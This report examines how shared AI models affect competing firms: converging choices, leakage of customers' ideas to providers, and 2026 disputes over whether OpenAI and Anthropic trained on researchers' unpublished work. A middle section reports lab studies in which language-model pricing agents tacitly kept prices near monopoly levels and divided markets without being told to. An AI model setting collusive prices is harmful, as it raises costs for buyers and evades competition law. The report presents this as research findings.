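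The results changed when each firm could hire only one person. If all firms used the same model, applicants who got jobs were more likely to get one they preferred, because the model's favourites received several offers and could choose among them. The firms did worst when they all shared one randomly chosen model, and best when each used a recent model from a different company. Those models' mistakes were more alike than those of randomly selected models, but their greater accuracy outweighed this.

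Making the same choice hurts firms more directly in product design than in hiring. Suppose 1,000 buyers want a refrigerator that orders its own seals and 600 want a quieter one. If both firms follow the model's recommendation to build the first, they sell 500 each. Birch would sell 600 by building the quieter one. If buyers split evenly between identical products and prices stay the same, Birch sells more with the second-best idea whenever it would attract more than half as many buyers as the best. Kim and colleagues describe a 2024 paper by Raghavan on such contests, in which firms gain from being accurate and from being different. In these contests, a firm may do better with a less accurate model if its competitors don't use it.

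None of this shows that real firms' products have become more alike. The hiring results come from simulations, and the experiments and grant proposals in the previous section involved individuals' work. To measure the effect on firms, researchers would have to compare rivals' products or strategies before and after the rivals adopted AI.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

A firm can also let a model set its prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two language-model agents each run an invented firm for 300 rounds. In every round, each agent saw the recent prices of both firms and its own sales and profits, wrote notes for its next turn, and set a price. The agents could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate or even that the competitor was a machine. Buyers could choose either product or neither, so the number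 of units firm 1 sold depended on both prices:

q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

In the basic version, each unit cost $1 to make. With this formula, two firms that each maximize their own profit in a single round would charge about $1.47. A monopolist that owned both would charge about $1.92 and earn about 50% more profit.

The agents, which ran on GPT-4, quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. How high they went depended on seemingly harmless wording in their instructions. Some agents were reminded only to focus on long-run profit, and their firms earned close to the monopoly profit. Others were also reminded that the cheaper firm usually sells more, and they charged less, though still more than the competitive price.

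The agents may have set high prices partly to avoid price wars. Most sentences in their notes that mentioned a price war were about avoiding one. To test this, the researchers went back to earlier points in the experiment, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it continue. Its prices rose substantially. The August 2026 version of the paper reports similar results with the newer GPT-5.2 and with firms that used different pricing agents. Alder and Birch might therefore reach high prices even if they used different models.

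How a firm sets up its agent matters as much as which model it uses. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a harsher market, where products are identical and the cheaper firm gets every sale. Most ordinary pricing algorithms end up charging little more than cost in this market. Language-model agents kept prices high when they saw the full history of both firms' prices and set one price each round. When they saw only a summary of past results and updated their pricing plan every 25 rounds, they moved towards the competitive price. In mixed markets, one agent sometimes held its price high while the other regularly undercut it, and both charged more than cost. A regulator who examined only the model and its instructions could therefore miss the risk of high prices.

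Agents can also avoid competing by dividing up the market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that chose how much of several goods to produce tended to specialize in different ones.

These are small laboratory markets, and real firms face more competitors, changing costs and customers who bargain. Outside the laboratory, a 2026 study by Adams and colleagues, cited by Fish and colleagues, found that markups grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing. The study does not separate language models from other AI pricing tools, and firms that were already gaining power over prices may have been more likely to adopt AI pricing.

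US antitrust law mainly punishes agreements to fix prices, so high prices that two AI agents reach separately may be legal. But Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance," so prosecutors may still expect firms to know what their software does.

Fish and colleagues also made sure that the provider would not train on the agents' requests, because training could have let the agents communicate indirectly. They call it an open question whether this could happen in practice. For example, if Alder's pricing agent included its strategy in requests from an account that allowed training, a later model might give Birch's agent some idea of how Alder responds to price cuts.

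### The RealPage case

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and several states sued it, and they later added six property management companies as defendants. The complaint described both leakage and convergence through a single supplier.

RealPage collected private information from the landlords who used its software, including signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), RealPage used this information to train its models and to calculate the rents it recommended to competing landlords. A landlord could therefore benefit from the information in a rival's leases without seeing them. In this report's terms, that is leakage of an idea, although the landlords had agreed to supply the data.

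The complaint also alleged that the software was designed to align rents. Rules called "guardrails" sometimes overrode the model, usually pushing rents up. Competing landlords discussed pricing at RealPage meetings. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used the software to price about a third of the one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, according to WSOC-TV, a local broadcaster.

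RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing, and a judge approved the settlement in 2026. The settlement treats training separately from runtime, its term for when the software calculates a recommendation.

| Activity | Restriction on RealPage | What RealPage may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | It may not use competing landlords' private data | Use the landlord's own data and public data, plus some private data under narrow exceptions |
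| Training | It may not use private data that is less than 12 months old or from active leases | Use older data, but not to model differences between areas smaller than a state, or smaller than the country in future models |
| Software features | It may not stop landlords from rejecting a recommendation, or limit rent cuts more than rent increases | Recommend rents |
| Meetings | It may not discuss pricing strategies, or market trends based on private data | Hold meetings on other subjects |

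A court-appointed monitor will check RealPage's compliance for three years. The age limit makes sense for rents, because a lease signed 18 months ago is a poor guide to what a rival charges today. It would do little to protect Alder, whose finding about door seals would be just as useful to Birch a year later.

Renters also sued RealPage and about 50 large landlords. In October 2026 a federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, as Strupp (2026) reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The companies that settled deny wrongdoing. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states is asking the court to let its own case against RealPage go ahead.

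### The state laws that followed

State legislators introduced 33 bills on algorithmic price fixing by July 2025, up from seven in 2024, according to Consumer Reports' *How U.S. States are Tackling Algorithmic Pricing*. Most were about rent. New York was the first state to ban landlords from setting rents with algorithmic pricing software, and several cities, including Philadelphia and Seattle, have similar bans. Connecticut's ban on rent-setting software that uses private competitor data took effect in January 2026. New Jersey's rent law takes effect in July 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*.

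California's law, also in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method used by two or more people that draws on competitors' data to influence a price or other commercial term. It is illegal to use one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or while coercing another person into adopting its recommendation. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the text is unclear about whether public competitor data counts.

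A chatbot might meet this definition if Alder and Birch each gave it the other's published prices and asked what to charge. But without a conspiracy or coercion, they would probably not be breaking this law. Courts have disagreed about pricing software under older antitrust law. Some judges have dismissed cases and others have let them proceed, often depending on whether the software used competitors' information.

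### The provider as a competitor

A provider that serves a whole industry can learn which tasks its customers value and may decide to sell a product that does them. In July 2026 Nadella called this kind of risk the "Reverse Information Paradox". Raj (2026), in *Satya Nadella coins 'Reverse Information Paradox', flags AI risks*, explains that the name refers to the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow observed that buyers cannot judge the value of information until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. In Nadella's version, the buyer of AI gives information away. Alder has to reveal its test results to get a useful plan, so it gives the provider know-how as well as money. According to Nolan (2026), Nadella argues that models learn from the "exhaust" of use, such as the prompts people write.

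Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, said in a television interview that AI companies were "stealing" their customers' "weights and alpha", by which he meant their business processes and data, as Tom's Hardware reported.

Karp and Nadella both had products to sell. Karp was promoting a Palantir system, built with Nvidia, that lets customers keep control of their AI. Microsoft sells rival tools, and The Next Web's *Nadella says you pay for AI twice* accused it of helping to build the trap because it has invested heavily in OpenAI. *Palantir CEO Alex Karp is wrong about the threat* (Kahn, 2026) argued that the leading AI companies do not threaten most enterprises in the way Karp claims, but that Palantir itself has something to lose.

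OpenAI and Anthropic say they do not train on business customers' data by default, but this does not address the worry that they learn from how customers use their models. Both companies publish studies of that use, as Chavez points out in *Big AI doesn't care about your data anymore* (2026). OpenAI analysed 17 million messages from 1,764 organizations by task and job title and matched them to the organizations' financial results. Anthropic analyses a million API transcripts for each edition of its Economic Index. Chavez, who runs a privacy software company, compares today's AI customers to newspapers that let Google sell their ads and learn what their readers were worth to advertisers.

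These studies do not show that a provider has used such information to enter a particular customer's market. Usage data also may not give providers a decisive lead. An article on competition in AI, summarized by the Harvard Business School AI Institute, found that AI companies have more trouble turning usage into better products than search engines and social networks did, because people's interactions with AI are more complex.

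The risk depends heavily on what a customer sells. A provider would need factories and repair crews to compete with Alder in refrigerators, but it could sell every refrigerator maker, including Birch, software that diagnoses worn seals. Firms that sell software are more exposed. Cursor's coding assistant, for example, competes with assistants from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models many coding assistants run on.

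### Are firms moving to models they run themselves?

Forlini found that companies were discussing "sovereign AI", which means controlling their own chips, cloud systems or models, but the evidence of interest is mostly what executives and consultants say. Protecting know-how is one motive, and Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* (2026) also describes complaints from large customers about money and regulation.

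Ramp's payment records for October 2026, three months after Nadella and Karp spoke, show no general move away from Anthropic and OpenAI. They would not show it if a firm kept its subscriptions but moved its most sensitive work to an open model on its own machines. This arrangement would suit Alder, which could analyse its test reports privately and use a commercial model for routine letters and code.

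Running its own model would not be enough to make Alder's ideas different from Birch's. If both firms download the same open model, they still share its weights, its mistakes and the ideas it tends to suggest. But Alder could fine-tune its copy on its own service records or train it to give more varied answers, and Birch would not get these changes by downloading the original.

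## How can leakage be told from coincidence when two users reach the same result?

If Birch launches a refrigerator that orders its own door seals, Alder will want to know whether its test report influenced the design. Several researchers faced a similar question in 2026. In three cases, they had typed unpublished work into a provider's AI tool, and the provider later announced a similar result. In a fourth case, two teams solved the same problem with the same model and submitted their papers within hours of each other, although neither had seen the other's work.

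In the three disputes, the rival was the provider itself, so a leak would have gone from a customer to the provider's own researchers. Proving such a leak is as hard as it would be for Alder.

### Buckmaster, Alpöge and the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Euler equations leave out viscosity, a fluid's internal friction, and mathematicians see finding blow-up in them as a step towards solving the Navier–Stokes problem.

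Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on such questions for almost a year as a private project. They relied heavily on Claude and Codex and put all their drafts into Codex. In their proofs, a smooth outside force pushes the fluid. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had earlier developed this approach, called forcing, with rougher forces.

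| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 15 | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force |
| August 28 | OpenAI starts training a new internal model |
| September 1 | OpenAI's researchers hear a rumour that somebody has solved two Millennium problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones |
| September 3 | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumours |
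| September 5 | OpenAI's agents prove blow-up for Navier–Stokes with a smooth force |
| September 6 | OpenAI finishes checking the proof with Lean, a program that verifies proofs mechanically, and contacts the pair |
| September 7 | The pair publish their results, and Buckmaster publishes his account of the dealings with OpenAI |
| September 8 | OpenAI publishes its proof |

Buckmaster worried that OpenAI might have raced down a path it had learned about from the pair's work, and that the private material in Codex might have played a role, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. He had asked OpenAI whether the model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. Smithsonian Magazine reported that OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training. He says he does not know whether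 OpenAI used the drafts.

OpenAI wrote in its announcement that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the pair's work before its release. According to The Next Web, research chief Mark Chen told reporters that no people or AI systems had searched user data to solve the problem. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, said, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models," as quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

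These denials cover staff access and hints in the prompts but not training, where OpenAI said it could not rule out some help from de-identified data. According to *your data never left your computer*, Chen defended that use of data as normal and said every company with a language model does the same.

The two sides also disagree about how alike the results are. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the approaches appeared to be different. The Euler results do differ, because the pair used an outside force and OpenAI's agents did not. But Scientific American reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's.

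The agents could have found that method without the pair's drafts. The official problem has four versions, and the two that ask for a blow-up allow a smooth outside force. OpenAI gave each version to a separate group of agents, so one group would have worked on the forced version even if nobody at the company had heard of the pair. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which probably included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. OpenAI's first version of the proof did not cite Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Riehl (2026), a mathematician, compared archived copies and found that OpenAI replaced the file on the day of publication with a version one page longer.

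It is not public whether the pair's Codex accounts allowed training or what OpenAI trained the new model on. Training began 13 days after the pair's Euler result and continued while the agents worked, so going by the dates alone, the pair's drafts could have been in the training data.

### Thom and the non-sofic group

In mathematics, a group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. A group is sofic if reshufflings of a finite set of objects can imitate any finite part of it as closely as one likes. For about 27 years, nobody knew whether every group was sofic. On July 31, 2026, a paper began to circulate with a non-sofic group that OpenAI's Astra model had constructed.

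Andreas Thom of TU Dresden found that a crucial step relied on a 2019 paper he had written with Gábor Kun. He and a colleague had also spent the previous months discussing the same techniques and possible extensions with ChatGPT. Thom had turned off model training in his account on June 29, but that did not show what had happened to his earlier conversations.

*On the existence of non-sofic groups* (Thom, 2026) recounts that Thom wrote to Bubeck and Mark Sellke, both OpenAI researchers, in early August. He asked whether his conversations with ChatGPT had been in the training data or accessible to the model while it worked on the problem. Sellke replied, "Regarding your conversations with ChatGPT: that did not happen."

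Thom let the matter rest until September 8, when OpenAI, in its Navier–Stokes announcement, treated access to user data and training on de-identified data as separate questions. He could no longer tell whether Sellke had denied both or only access. He raised this on the social network Mastodon that week, and OpenAI had not responded publicly by September 10, according to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026). On September 11 he published his account on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog, where he called Sellke's answer "materially misleading".

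Thom's best reason for suspicion is that the model used his approach, and used it skilfully, when most specialists considered others more promising, including one based on quantum games. But he concedes that the techniques were public and that their use is therefore no evidence that his conversations influenced the model. A system that can try many published methods may well find a neglected one without a hint. The case for leakage would be stronger if the proof contained something that Thom had told ChatGPT and never published, but he has not pointed to any such detail.

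### The Copenhagen team and the CRISPR-like enzymes

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. As of early October nobody knew what the new system does.

On September 27 the New York Times reported a challenge to this account, in an article that The Irish Times also ran as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had shared unpublished work with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched it. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, October 8, 2026) quotes him calling it "essentially the same finding."

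Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that Anthropic had understated how much people guided the search. If so, Anthropic gave Claude too much credit, but those people could have been drawing on ordinary expertise in the field. Both groups could also have found the same enzymes separately by searching the same public DNA databases for unusual patterns.

Anthropic answered that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot access them. This goes further than OpenAI's denial because it covers training. But to judge Anthropic's denial, an outsider would need to know whether the Copenhagen team used personal or business accounts and which transcripts Anthropic meant.

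### Two encryption proofs in one day

Nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Unclonable encryption uses this fact to stop a thief from splitting an encrypted message into two versions that both reveal the text to anyone with the key. Cryptographers had wanted an efficient scheme that was secure without special assumptions.

A speaker raised this open question at the Simons Institute in Berkeley in 2026. Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, and Amit Sahai, a professor at UCLA, both heard it and pursued it separately. Ragavan estimated that about 15 days passed between the idea and the papers. According to Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*, Sahai and Prabhanjan Ananth of UC Santa Barbara submitted their paper at 10:35 a.m. Pacific time on a Thursday, and Ragavan submitted his at 1:53 p.m. the same day.

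Both papers credit OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas, but the researchers used it differently. Ragavan let it run for two hours at a time, checked its progress and redirected it. Ananth and Sahai ran it inside a UCLA system that gets models to propose and criticize solutions.

Leakage through training is very unlikely here. OpenAI had only just released the model, so one team's sessions could have helped the other only if OpenAI had trained on them and replaced the weights within about two weeks, which nobody has suggested. Ananth said he had been preparing himself for such an overlap, because everybody has access to the same tool.

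Just before submitting, Ananth remembered seeing the model's first proposed scheme somewhere. Anne Broadbent of the University of Ottawa and several collaborators had published essentially the same construction earlier that year, and the new papers' contribution was a proof that such a scheme is secure. If Broadbent's construction had existed only in a private chat, the resemblance would have looked like strong evidence of a leak.

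### The rival explanations

At least five things could explain why a model's result resembles a user's unpublished work.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | What it does not explain |
|---|---|---|
| The provider trained on the user's data | Buckmaster, Alpöge, Thom and the Copenhagen team had all shared related work; OpenAI cannot rule out de-identified data in the Navier–Stokes case | Why nothing in the results is known to come only from the private work |
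| Staff read the user's data | None is public, and both companies deny it | The encryption papers |
| A rumour showed that a problem might be solvable | OpenAI says a rumour prompted its Navier–Stokes effort | The choice of method, unless the rumour included it |
| Both sides built on the same published work | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers, Kun and Thom's theorem, Broadbent's construction | Why the results came so close together |
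| Both sides gave the same model the same question | The encryption papers | Most of the Copenhagen case, where Anthropic's agents ran a search of their own |

Training on the user's data is the hardest of these to confirm or rule out. The earlier experiment with metaphors suggests that a few texts can easily strengthen an idea a model already favours but can barely establish a new one. If that also holds for proofs, Thom's chats could at most have made the model more likely to try a published method it already knew. That influence would be almost impossible to see in the finished proof.

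The rumour did not depend on access to anyone's data. Willison compares it to computer security, where, according to Anil Madhavapeddy, a rumour of a flaw can be enough for someone to find it by setting agents to search for it. A company that knows a solution exists knows where to spend its money. Willison estimated that the tokens OpenAI used on all its attempted problems would have cost customers $15 million at Astra's prices. About 43% of those tokens, worth roughly $6.5 million, went to Navier–Stokes.

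The rumour was also wrong. Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved a Millennium problem, and OpenAI learned this only after finishing its own proof. A false rumour can evidently prompt such work as effectively as a true one. If Birch heard that Alder had found the cause of most refrigerator breakdowns, it could set agents to work on the question that afternoon, and no contract between Alder and its AI provider would prevent that.

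Several explanations can be true at once. In the Navier–Stokes case, the rumour explains when OpenAI started, and the published work on forcing could explain the method. OpenAI's resources explain the speed, since a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof. Training on the pair's drafts could still have contributed, but little remains that only training would explain. The pair had also used OpenAI's models for much of their work, so a newer model from the same company might produce similar approaches.

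In Thom's case, the published theorem accounts for the method, while the choice of an unfashionable approach remains a weak reason for suspicion.

### Why a match proves little

Bayes' rule shows how far a match should change someone's mind:

P(leak | match) = P(match | leak) × P(leak) / [P(match | leak) × P(leak) + P(match | no leak) × P(no leak)]

P(leak) is the estimated chance of a leak before the match is known, and P(match | leak) is the chance of a match if there was a leak. All the numbers that follow are invented.

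Suppose Alder thinks there is a 1% chance that its report influenced the model Birch uses. If it did, Birch will propose the self-ordering seal 90% of the time. If it did not, Birch will still propose it 50% of the time, because the idea is fairly obvious. Among 10,000 such pairs of firms, 100 have a leak, and 90 of those match. Of the other 9,900 pairs, 4,950 match anyway. Only 90 of the 5,040 matches involve a leak, so a match should raise Alder's estimate from 1% to about 1.8%.

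The answer changes greatly with the chance of a match without a leak, and with the suspicion Alder starts from.

| Chance of a match without a leak | Suspicion after a match, starting from 1% | Suspicion after a match, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8% | 31% |
| 10% | 8.3% | 69% |
| 1% | 48% | 96% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 99.6% |

Much of the argument in real cases is about the first column. Thom argues that his method was unfashionable, which would make a match without a leak unlikely. The public theorem and the model's ability to try many approaches make such a match more likely. The encryption papers show that a strong model can lead two teams to the same result within hours when the question is precise and much of the groundwork is already published.

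How strongly to suspect leakage at the start depends on other facts, such as whether the account allowed training. A firm that used a business account and has no reason to doubt the provider's promise not to train on its data should start with little suspicion. A researcher who spent months explaining a rare technique on a personal account with training switched on has grounds to start with more.

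A shared mistake is stronger evidence of leakage than a shared general idea, such as using an outside force, because it has far fewer innocent explanations. If Alder's draft and Birch's plan contained the same wrong part number for the pressure sensor, coincidence would be a poor explanation, though both firms might have copied the number from the same catalogue.

People also notice matches and overlook the cases where nothing matched. Suppose 10,000 research groups each discuss an open problem with a chatbot in one year, and for 1% of them someone else happens to publish the same result soon afterwards. This would produce 100 alarming stories without any leaks. The number of public disputes is therefore a poor guide to how often leaks happen.

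### What evidence would decide a case

Most of the useful evidence is in the provider's hands.

| Evidence | Question it could answer |
|---|---|
| The date when the model's training data ends | Could the model have trained on the text at all? |
| The account type and the history of its training setting | Was the provider allowed to train on the text? |
| Records of which conversations went into which training set | Did it train on the text? |
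| Logs of who opened the user's conversations | Did staff read them? |
| The prompts given to the model or agents | Did somebody pass on a hint? |
| A canary that the user planted in advance | Did the model train on this user's text? |
| Retraining without the user's data | Did the data make a difference? |

Dates can quickly rule out leakage through training if the user wrote the text after the model's training data ended. They help much less with a model still in training, such as the one OpenAI used on Navier–Stokes, because the company would have to list the data it added at each stage.

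Account records are the easiest evidence to check, because they concern only the person who is asking. They can show that the provider had no permission to train on a conversation, but not whether it did so anyway. Finding that out requires searching the training data, which is much harder once the provider has separated the text from the account. A search for the user's sentences would also miss an approval or correction that had been turned into a score for reinforcement learning.

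A canary, such as an invented definition with a unique name, has to be planted before the dispute. Thom could have put one into his chats and asked later models about it. He presumably did not, but an odd notation or an uncorrected error in his old chats might serve instead. If a model repeated it, that model would very probably have trained on his text, but this would not show that the text had helped with the proof. If no model repeated it, that would show little, because a model seldom memorizes something it has seen only once.

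The most direct way to measure the influence of the user's data would be to retrain the model without it. For the Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI would have to repeat both the training and a search costing millions of dollars, probably several times.

A cheaper test would use a saved version of the model from before the user's text could have entered training. If that version found the same route with the same prompts and budget, the match could be explained without a leak. If it failed, the result would be ambiguous, since an older model may be weaker. OpenAI could try this for Thom with a version that predates his conversations.

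Neither side in a dispute will want to publish the evidence, because the provider regards its training data as a trade secret and the user wants to keep the drafts private. An independent auditor could examine both under a duty of confidence and publish only the conclusion. How much this would help depends on how well the auditor can search the training data for the drafts.

In the invented example, suppose the match has raised Alder's suspicion of a leak from 20% to 31%, and an auditor then finds no trace of the report in the training data. If the search would have found a leaked report 95% of the time, the suspicion falls to about 2%. If de-identification reduces that rate to 50%, the suspicion falls only to 18%. An auditor should therefore test the search first, for instance by checking whether it finds conversations that the provider knows it trained on.

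Outsiders have little to go on without such an audit. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from December 2025, marks some items as "Not disclosed".

A court could order a provider to keep evidence and hand it over. *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* (Willison, 2025) reported that after OpenAI's general duty to save logs in the New York Times case ended, it still had to keep data on ChatGPT accounts the newspaper had flagged. A researcher who sued could ask for a similarly narrow order covering one account. Acting early and keeping the chats would help, because a user who deletes them to protect an idea may also destroy the evidence that it was taken.

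### Has any provider carried out such a check?

By early December 2026, no provider appears to have offered an independent audit in any of these disputes or published the results of one. OpenAI came closest by offering to let Buckmaster and Alpöge see all the prompts it had used and, later, the proof. The prompts could show whether staff had told the agents to use a particular method, but not what the model had trained on.

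OpenAI did revise other statements. In its August announcement of the non-sofic group, the company had said that a decade had passed without progress on the problem. Thom objected that the proof depended on his 2019 paper, Sellke agreed that the wording needed to change, and OpenAI revised it. The company also replaced its Navier–Stokes paper within a day.

OpenAI does not appear to have changed its sentence about de-identified data since first publishing it. On September 13, *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) referred to the company's "initial account", which could imply a later version, but none seems to be public.

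Thom has asked OpenAI to disclose the privacy settings that applied to his conversations, the datasets and model versions involved, and what it means by de-identified data derived from usage. A full answer would reveal a lot about how OpenAI trains its models. But the company could tell Thom which settings applied to his account, and whether any of his conversations were eligible for training before June 29, without revealing anything about the model.
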